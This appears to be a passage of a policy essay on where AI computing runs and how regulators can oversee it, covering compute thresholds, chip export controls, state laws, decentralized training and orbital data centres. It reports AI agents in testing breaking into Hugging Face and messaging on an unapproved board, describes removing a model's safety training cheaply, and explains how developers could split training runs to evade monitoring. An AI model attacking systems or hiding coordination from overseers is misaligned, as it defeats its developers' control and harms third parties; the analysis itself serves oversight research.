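Finding a new learning method takes experiments, and these need computing too. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an AI that redesigned itself would have to train each new version before it could benefit, and a human-level version would need 10^24 to 10^26 operations. It put the world's stock at fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 operations a day. At the upper estimate, the first step would occupy every chip for a day, and if each further step needed ten times as much computing, the second would take ten days. The stock has since grown to the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, so the two steps would now take about two hours and 19 hours, if all the chips could work as one machine.

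A team with one card running at 10^14 operations per second would need over 300 years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. Byrnes avoids this problem only by rejecting the reply's estimate of what training requires, so the underlying disagreement is about how efficient the brain is.

If Byrnes's estimate is right, experiments that need little hardware would help large companies too. A team with one card could do 26 two-week training runs in a year, while a company with 100,000 such cards could do 2.6 million. Byrnes answers that people collectively try far more ideas on small machines than on the biggest ones, so a university group or start-up could easily find the method first. That is plausible, particularly while the largest companies concentrate on language models. But he also expects progress to come through researchers who publish small demonstrations, which the companies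 can read.

The other reply is that no matter who finds the method, large companies would run it on larger machines and get a more capable AI. Byrnes considered this in 2023 and did not deny it, but he answered that a human-level AI on a gaming PC could already help someone cause a pandemic, and that the owners of stronger systems might fail to prevent it. This is a serious point about danger and about whether regulators could keep track of so many machines, but the most capable version would still run in a data centre.

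That conclusion might not hold under his 2025 forecast. If a system went from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run, its owners might reach superintelligence before anyone else noticed the method. The most capable AI would then briefly run on a small machine. Yudkowsky's version also included such a period, which ended when the AI acquired more computers.

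### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, to answer the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Nobody had proved the conjecture despite a $1 million prize, but he did not think this meant the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated, since "lots of math proofs are elegant in hindsight".

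On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

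Byrnes's example is out of date, but his reasoning still holds. He needed only a problem that stayed open for a long time despite a large reward and then turned out to be solvable, and the Riemann hypothesis is now one. It gives less support to his hope for a simple answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may yet find a short proof, as they have for other theorems whose first proofs were long.

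Byrnes also expected language models to remain helpful tools, comparable to programming software or a search engine, and doubted that they would discover the new method themselves. The proof is more damaging to this prediction, because a model that supplies a crucial idea in a famous proof is doing more than such a tool does. Proving a theorem still differs from inventing a learning algorithm, because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas researchers have to train a new algorithm to find out how well it works. But if language models can help find the method, the companies with the most computing to run them have an advantage in the search. Byrnes anticipated this possibility and wrote that he was not sure he cared, because he was concerned with what would happen after the discovery.

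### Why the record cannot settle it

Past training runs show how much computing people needed with the methods they knew, so evidence from large language models, however many there are, can't rule out Byrnes's main claim that a method exists that needs far less computing. Somebody could prove the claim by building such a system, but failed attempts wouldn't disprove it, because nobody can try every possible algorithm.

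Years of unsuccessful searching still count for something. Suppose that in 2011 a reader gave even odds that a small team would make the discovery within 30 years, and thought every year equally likely. After 15 years without success, the probability that it will still happen in the remaining 15 is:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the reader should have become more doubtful without dismissing the idea. Someone who had expected the discovery within ten years would have had to change their mind much more.

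Some of Byrnes's other claims are easier to test. In 2025 he thought AGI would probably arrive between 2030 and 2050. He also wrote that language models would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. A model that did so would refute his view of language models, but there could still be an undiscovered method that needs less computing power.

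## What people concluded about oversight, and what was built

If a few people with one ordinary computer could build advanced AI, a regulator would have very little to inspect. The lawyer Matthew Scherer started from roughly this assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), when few legal scholars had written about regulating AI. He argued that with earlier dangers, regulators knew who was responsible and where to find them. A nuclear plant or a chemical works cost so much that only governments and large companies could build one, and the staff had to be on site.

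AI research did not seem to require large resources. Professor John McGinnis wrote in 2009 that institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. Scherer thought even this overstated the cost, because anyone with a fairly modern computer, or even a smartphone, could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station.

Scherer described such research as discreet, because it needed little visible infrastructure; diffuse, because people far apart could work on the same component; discrete, because people could design separate components without coordinating; and opaque, because a developer could keep the inner workings secret.

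He concluded that rules applied in advance would be hard to make effective. A country could regulate its own citizens' part in a project without much affecting the rest, and a company that disliked the rules could move the work abroad. After an accident, courts might not be able to tell which of many contributors had caused it. IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary on the article, similarly said that AI "would seem to elude traditional regulatory structures".

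Scherer still saw a role for regulation and proposed an agency that would certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for accidents, while makers of uncertified ones would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful.

Other writers were more hopeful about oversight because they expected advanced AI to run on an isolated computer, where its operators could limit the damage by restricting its connections to the outside world. Companies soon connected their systems to the internet instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began giving it web access the following March, and today's agents need such access for much of their work.

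### The four properties today

Scherer's examples of discreet research are about writing code, which people can still do anywhere on a laptop. But nobody can train a frontier model discreetly. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana cost $35 billion, and its owner could not move it abroad to escape a new law.

He had allowed for this, writing that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. He cited an estimate of 10^18 operations per second for the brain, about 30 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015, and noted that governments, research institutions and large companies owned most such machines. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014. His pessimism therefore depended on an assumption about computing that he considered unsettled.

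His example of diffuse work was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. Its users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015, and on one day that month nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes. AI developers still share software this way, but a single company directs the training of each leading model, even when the work is spread across several buildings. Projects that join strangers' computers over the internet have trained much smaller models.

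The worry about discrete components has held up better. The largest companies train their own weights, but they buy chips from one firm, use software libraries from many others and sell their models to businesses that add tools and data. If the resulting product harms someone, any of these parties might be at fault. The European Union's AI Act responds by giving separate duties to the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the EU if the supplier's documentation falls short.

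AI systems are more opaque than Scherer expected. He compared AI with cars, which have about 30,000 parts that mechanics understand well, and thought a law could make AI more transparent by requiring companies to publish their code. Publishing the code of a neural network would reveal much less than he hoped. Anyone can download the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, but nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them.

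### Computing becomes the thing to regulate

In 2018 the case for regulating hardware was still unusual. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that policy reports mentioned computing power only as one cause of recent progress. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed more powerful computers alongside big data and better algorithms but discussed them little further. Hwang pointed out that few companies make chips and that chips are easier to monitor than software or data. He also expected ethical codes for AI researchers to become harder to enforce as more people used the technology, which would make control over computing more valuable.

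Sastry and colleagues developed this into a programme for governments in 2024. They argued that large-scale computing is easy to detect and also "excludable", meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. The holder can also expel a hacker after discovering the intrusion. Governments have much less power over published ideas. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

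Computing is also easy to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a building and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each, while nobody has a good way to measure how much talent a laboratory employs. Very few companies make the chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres.

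Because computation can be measured, a law can set a numerical threshold for it. President Biden's 2023 order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might help someone design a weapon. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training computation passes a threshold. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* gives that threshold as 10^25 operations and adds that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or foreseeing that they will. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

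The price of reaching the European threshold follows from figures that Sastry and colleagues used. They assumed that an H100 chip performs 990 × 10^12 operations per second at most and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice:

10^25 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.3) = 3.4 × 10^10 seconds, or 9.4 million chip-hours

At their price of $5.60 an hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $52 million. They put the cost of 10^26 operations at no less than $100 million, but their own inputs give more than $500 million. The $100 million figure matches the cost of the 2 × 10^25 operations they list for GPT-4. At $2 an hour, a more recent rental price, 10^25 operations would cost about $19 million.

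As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold covers more and more companies. France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a procedure for developers to contest a model's classification. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, though Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

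The same threshold also misses capable models. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so its main training run took roughly:

6 × 37 × 10^9 weights × 14.8 × 10^12 tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet it did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. Raising the threshold would spare more small firms but would also exclude more models like DeepSeek-V3. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training, and Sastry and colleagues note that a developer can sometimes match a larger model by running many copies of a smaller one and choosing the best answer.

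### What today's rules attach to

Governments now regulate AI at several points, and each gives officials a different view of what is happening.

| Rule | Attaches to | What officials can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | sales and shipments of chips | the buyer, the number of chips and the stated destination | smuggling, and what the chips compute |
| US rule of 19 November 2026 | chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | large Chinese customers of those data centres | customers who hide behind another company |
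| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | documents, test results and the model itself | capable models that needed less training |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | large developers | safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | smaller developers, and incidents nobody noticed |

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Customs officers can stop chips at the border because they are physical objects. According to Sastry and colleagues, buyers in early 2024 were already trying to get around the controls by smuggling chips, buying slightly weaker ones that the rules did not cover, or renting computing in another country. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually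 leave the United States with less influence over it.

Renting was the gap in chip export controls that most affected where AI runs. A company in Beijing could rent American chips in another country and train a model on them without importing any. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

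*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A rule about rented machines could therefore have a large effect, but it depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers really are, and a Chinese company could rent through a firm registered in another country. Even an honest operator may know only how many chips a customer uses and how much data moves between them.

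American states regulate the companies that develop advanced AI. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing serious risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and protects employees who report dangers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date as New York's law. From 2028 it will be the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

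Scherer had doubted that a single state could have much effect, because AI research was easy to move. He was wrong about the largest American companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California and none would want to give up customers in New York. He was closer to the truth about everyone else, because a state has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

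The state laws rely heavily on the companies, which write their own safety frameworks and usually learn of incidents before any official does. Audits in Illinois should provide an outside check, but not for at least another year. The fines are also small. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

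The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. Three per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue in August would be about $3.2 billion.

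The Commission has started to use its powers, though so far mainly to ask questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. National governments are further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their own enforcement.

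### Weights that people have already copied

None of these rules can recall published weights, and Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers are running them. A developer's safety training offers limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can change them. In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using $200 and a single graphics chip. The model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

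Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully prevent this, since hackers or employees can steal them. A criminal group or foreign government that got stolen weights would be hard to monitor and would probably not worry about a fine.

The best open-weight models are too big for home computers, so a government can still order the companies that host them to refuse a customer. Kryś and colleagues add that running a model at large scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. But a criminal who needs just one copy of a smaller model can run it at home, and such models are only about a year behind the frontier.

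Sastry and colleagues deliberately accept part of this gap by recommending that the rules exempt consumer hardware, because monitoring home computers would reveal a great deal about people's private lives. That exemption would not reassure Byrnes, who expects one gaming card to be enough for a superhuman AI. Sastry and colleagues propose using the computing that governments can influence to defend against the computing they can't, for instance by having larger models find security holes before attackers do. Nobody knows whether defenders will stay far enough ahead for this to work.

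### Training in many places

Officials who look for one enormous building could miss a training run that uses several smaller ones. Biden's order, for example, required owners to report a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second only if its chips were in a single data centre. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have been below the limit at both, although the two together exceeded it. The order also had a separate threshold for training runs, which did not depend on the number of buildings.

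A developer could also try to hide a run from cloud companies by splitting it among them. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a large bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among 12 cloud companies, each would see about 8 × 10^24, less than the European threshold. The developer would still break the law by not reporting the total, but no single cloud company would have the evidence.

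The cloud companies could look for regular bursts of data between customers' machines. But the methods that let scattered computers train together also make these bursts rarer. When Prime Intellect and its volunteers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, their computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also delay some exchanges to disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues consider the work on customer checks and monitoring too slow to deal with this.

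Computing policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the danger is exaggerated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they split the work between sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing and could share that information with one another. Anyone who secretly built many small data centres would still have to connect them with a lot of optical fibre, and the construction would be visible.

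Their argument is convincing for the initial training of the largest models, because the number of owners matters more than the number of buildings. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, and *Transformer* reports that this stage could be harder to monitor. It doesn't apply to a developer who needs much less computing power than frontier models require.

A volunteer network is also harder to stop than a company. A court can order a company to switch off its training run. In a network without a central coordinator, the participants check one another's work, and training continues when some of them leave, so a regulator would have to find and persuade them one by one. Kryś and colleagues found no training network that had become fully decentralised by 2025, but several developers had made this their goal.

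### Models inside the laboratory

Many product safety rules start to apply when a company sells the product. A frontier model can be useful or dangerous before then, because its developer uses it to write software, run experiments and test its abilities. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that this internal use might be riskier than a public release if a company took too few precautions, since the model could have access to private code and to its own weights.

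Laws based on the amount of computation used in training can in principle apply at this stage, because training comes first. The European rule requires developers to notify the Commission once they expect to cross the threshold, which may be months before a customer sees the model. It is less clear how much the Commission can do with the notice, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. California's law requires large developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state learns little beyond what the company has concluded.

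Officials can't tell from chip controls whether a company is using its chips to serve customers or to run an unreleased model. To find out, they need access to the company's records or staff.

### Harm in another company's computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

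Neither OpenAI, which developed the agents, nor Hugging Face, which they attacked, could see the whole event. Someone counting chips at OpenAI would have noticed nothing unusual, because an agent attacking a website uses the same hardware as one repairing a program. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems but not the models behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

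Reporting rules would have helped only afterwards. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days starts when the developer discovers an incident, and this developer discovered it late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. He wanted the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The investigation also shows why it is still important to examine the developer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices to understand what the agents had done. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The investigators could not have learned how the agents had reasoned or cooperated from Hugging Face's records alone. But they arrived weeks after the attack and needed OpenAI's permission to enter.

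Oversight of agents therefore has to cover the connection between the two companies as well as the computers at each end. A developer can restrict which outside systems an agent may contact and stop it if it ignores those limits. A website owner can require automated visitors to identify themselves, and can block them. These are ordinary security measures, and they apply whether the model took 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train.

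### How long computing will remain useful

Supporters of regulating computing can point out that the leading models still need enormous numbers of chips. Kryś and colleagues wrote about ways to escape detection but still consider export controls worthwhile. They suggest extending those controls to memory speed and the links between chips, because distributed training reduces the need for some kinds of networking but not for fast chips.

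Critics can point to the trend in efficiency. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 followed 21 months later with about a sixth of the training computation. If the two were equally capable, the computation needed for that level fell by a factor of:

6^(12/21) = 2.8 each year

A single pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, but it agrees with the threefold yearly improvement that some researchers estimate. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^23 about four and a half years from now. On the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, a hundred chips could perform that training in 39 days, for less than $200,000 in rent. Any compute threshold low enough to cover such a project would also cover a great many harmless ones.

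Sastry and colleagues think the importance of this trend depends on whether a danger comes from having the best model or from having a particular ability. The best models will probably continue to need large data centres for as long as extra computing keeps improving them, so a country worried about a rival's military lead can keep counting chips. But a model that could help a terrorist design a disease would be just as dangerous in five years, when far more people could afford to train one. Some specialised models already take relatively little computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations.

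For dangers of the second kind, rules on computing mainly provide time. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, where officials know which companies to question, and others can reproduce them cheaply only later. Governments could use the interval to test the models and prepare defences. Hwang warned in 2018 that the rules might help shorten this interval, since developers who can't rely on getting chips have a stronger reason to learn to do without them.

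## Testing today's forecasts against the earlier mistakes

How much time a rule on computing provides depends on where AI will run in a few years, and people are making new forecasts about that. Readers can check them for the assumptions that misled earlier forecasters. In the table, "held" means the leading AI systems of late 2026 match the assumption, and "failed" means they don't. A "failed" in the first column doesn't rule out a more efficient method that nobody has found yet.

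| Forecast | Computing needed | Hardware price or speed | Who pays | Links between machines | Cost of serving | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, home computer or robot (1998) | failed | held | failed | not addressed | failed | failed |
| Bostrom, fastest supercomputer (1998) | failed | held | held | held | not addressed | not addressed |
| Volunteer network, a possibility Bostrom raised (1998) | failed | held | failed | failed | not addressed | not addressed |
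| Kurzweil, $1,000 machine (2005) | failed | failed | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed |
| Carr, rented computing (2005) | not addressed | not addressed | held | held | held | not addressed |
| Yudkowsky, small team (2008) | failed | not addressed | failed | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed |
| Hanson, many developers (2008) | held | not addressed | held | not addressed | not addressed | failed |
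| Legg, computing no longer the issue (2009) | failed | failed, by two years | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed |
| Kuffner, cloud robots (2010) | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | held | held | held |
| Levine, end of the cloud (2016) | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | failed | not addressed | failed |

Half of the table's 60 cells read "not addressed". The most common omission is the cost of serving a finished model, which is a large part of why AI runs in data centres. Seven forecasts have a mark for the amount of computing needed, and six of those were too low. The forecasters did better on how fast hardware would improve, where three of five assumptions held. Moravec and Levine would also score better if the table covered self-driving cars, which run their models on board.

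### What studies of forecasting records add

Most research on the accuracy of AI forecasts is about dates. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

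The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that finding came from a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how each author had arrived at the predicted date. They agreed. The comparison had counted Moravec and Kurzweil each as both an expert and a non-expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, 54 per cent of the predictions by researchers working on general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The groups did seem to differ, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

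In the same paper, Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", steady work by many people, from "insight", and argue that grind is much easier to predict. This helps explain the table. Faster chips came from grind, but how much computing a humanlike AI needs depends on the learning method, and in the 1990s nobody knew which method would work. They criticise forecasters who reason from Moore's law to AI without showing that no new insight is needed, and cite Bostrom as an example. The criticism of Bostrom is a little unfair, since he had listed software as a separate requirement.

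Kurzweil published so many dated predictions that volunteers could grade them in bulk. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from a book published in 1999, into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website, was harsher, with 30 per cent of ratings true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 of them "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

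His predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of them. About half of the ratings were "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The graders were unanimous on only five predictions, which they all rated "false". All five were about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images.

Loose wording accounts for some of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. In 2005 he said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. IEEE Spectrum points out that if he only meant that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, this had already happened when he said it. The number of predictions also depends on how the grader divides the text. One passage forecast intelligent roads for long journeys and conventional local roads. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting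 no change to local roads.

At least one of the predictions for 2009 was about where computing would happen. Kurzweil expected people to harvest the internet's unused computing power, "creating virtual parallel supercomputers with human brain hardware capacity". Projects such as Folding@home did harvest it. Whether they reached the capacity of a human brain depends on which estimate of that capacity is used, because Kurzweil's was a hundred times Moravec's. A grader could reasonably mark the prediction right or wrong, and neither grade would have helped a reader in 2009 work out where AI was going to run.

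These studies are therefore weak guides to forecasts of place. Hardly any of the predictions they cover mention a machine, and the few that do share assumptions. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all started from the brain, so their errors are partly one error made three times. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the number of independent cases that a group is worth:

independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

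If the ten forecasts in the table had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would provide as much information as 1.8 independent forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines just five predictions closely, far too few to yield a success rate. Graders, including anyone who fills in the table above, also know what happened, so a correct forecast can seem obvious and a wrong one silly.

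AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. AI Impacts suspects a bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and to publish. That is a reason to check each assumption in a new forecast separately, since prices, speeds and lags can be measured long before the predicted date.

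### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit is always in sunlight, and some companies want to use that sunlight to power AI. The news site Gizmodo reported in April 2026 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expected space to be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Even counting from the date of the article, that means spring 2029 at the latest.

Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that on 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, allowed SpaceX to launch a million such satellites. The FCC's deadlines are much later than Musk's forecast. SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If the company left the second half until the last two years, it would have to launch about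 680 satellites a day.

Google is at an earlier stage. Its Project Suncatcher put a prototype satellite into orbit on 1 October (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite is the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It carries four of the AI chips that Google uses in its data centres on Earth, to test how they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

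Musk's forecast depends on the price of a launch. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, an analysis by a consultancy, says that launch costs make orbital computing considerably more expensive for now, and that the case for it depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket bringing them below $100 per kilogram. A rough calculation shows how little room there is even at that price. On Earth, a kilowatt of power for five years costs:

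43,800 hours × $0.08 per kilowatt-hour = $3,500

Assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and five years of operation, a satellite would save about $3,500 in electricity per kilowatt. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, a satellite that weighs more than 35 kilograms per kilowatt would cost more to launch than it saves. At $1,000 per kilogram, the limit is 3.5 kilograms per kilowatt, including solar panels, chips and cooling equipment.

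Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus has $7 billion of hardware and needs 300 megawatts of power, or about $23,000 of hardware per kilowatt. On these figures, free electricity would reduce the combined cost of hardware and power by only about 13 per cent. Avoiding shortages of land and grid connections is a better reason to put data centres in orbit than saving money.

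Cooling adds weight. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a SpaceX design with 150 kilowatts of power. An ideal surface at 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, radiates:

5.67 × 10^−8 × 330^4 = 672 watts per square metre

Radiating 150 kilowatts of heat takes about 223 square metres of surface, slightly more than a singles tennis court. A panel that radiates from both sides needs half that area, but sunlight and heat from the Earth would add to it. Engineers know how to build such radiators, and the main question is how much they weigh.

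Repairs are harder to plan for. The Next Web points out that chip designers release a new generation every two to three years, and that replacing a chip in orbit takes another launch or a robot. Radiation can also flip bits and destroy circuits. One remedy is to run three copies of a system and use the majority result, which triples the hardware. Google's test should help show whether ordinary chips can work without this redundancy. If its four chips fail much sooner than the same model does on the ground, the economics of computing in orbit will look worse for every company planning it.

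Links between satellites matter much more for training than for inference. At the 2,500 watts per chip that NVIDIA plans for on the ground, a satellite with 150 kilowatts could run about 60 Rubin chips, enough to hold a large model and answer many customers in batches without contacting another satellite. A training machine with as many chips as Colossus would need more than 3,000 satellites exchanging data over their links. According to the FCC notice on SpaceX's application, the system will rely mainly on optical links between satellites. Google has trained a small model over fairly slow links between distant data centres, so training across satellites may be possible, but a frontier model is far larger.

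SpaceX itself was more cautious in its filing for investors, where it said that the plans rely on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires such warnings, and they protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what its engineers think.

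Kurzweil made a similar mistake when he predicted that $1,000 would buy a certain computing speed by a given date, but the price fell too slowly. Musk's forecast will have failed if, in spring 2029, an hour on a chip in orbit still costs more than an hour on a comparable chip on the ground.

Putting computers in orbit makes some parts of oversight easier and others harder. Nobody can launch thousands of satellites secretly, and the size of each satellite's solar panels indicates roughly how much power it has. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and the operator's staff and records remain on the ground. But after launch, an inspector can't count the chips or unplug them. The FCC's conditions cover frequencies, orbits and deadlines. The agency ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction,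 so it is unlikely to ask which models are running. According to Smith, only five of the nine companies with such plans are American and will need FCC approval.

### A gaming card and a nine-gigawatt machine

Ahmad Osman, whose company Osmantic helps customers run models on their own hardware, made a forecast in the opposite direction. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that within about 18 months, by late 2027, a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights. GLM 5.2 currently needs a server with eight workstation cards or a large machine under a desk. Osman expects somebody to train an equally good model small enough for the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. GLM 5.2 itself takes up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

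The forecast depends on how fast models get smaller for the same ability. Osman relies on the "densing law", which researchers derived from 51 open models and five benchmarks. They found that the number of weights needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. He already runs models with 27 billion weights on such cards, so shrinking GLM 5.2 to that size would take:

744 ÷ 27 = 27.6, or 4.8 halvings

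4.8 × 3.5 months = 17 months

That agrees with his date, but one of his examples gives a slower rate. He says a model with 27 billion weights surpassed Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3 after about 21 months, a 15-fold reduction in size, or one halving every 5.4 months. At that rate, GLM 5.2 would take about 26 months, until the second half of 2028. The true rate may be faster, because the smaller model must have matched the larger one before surpassing it.

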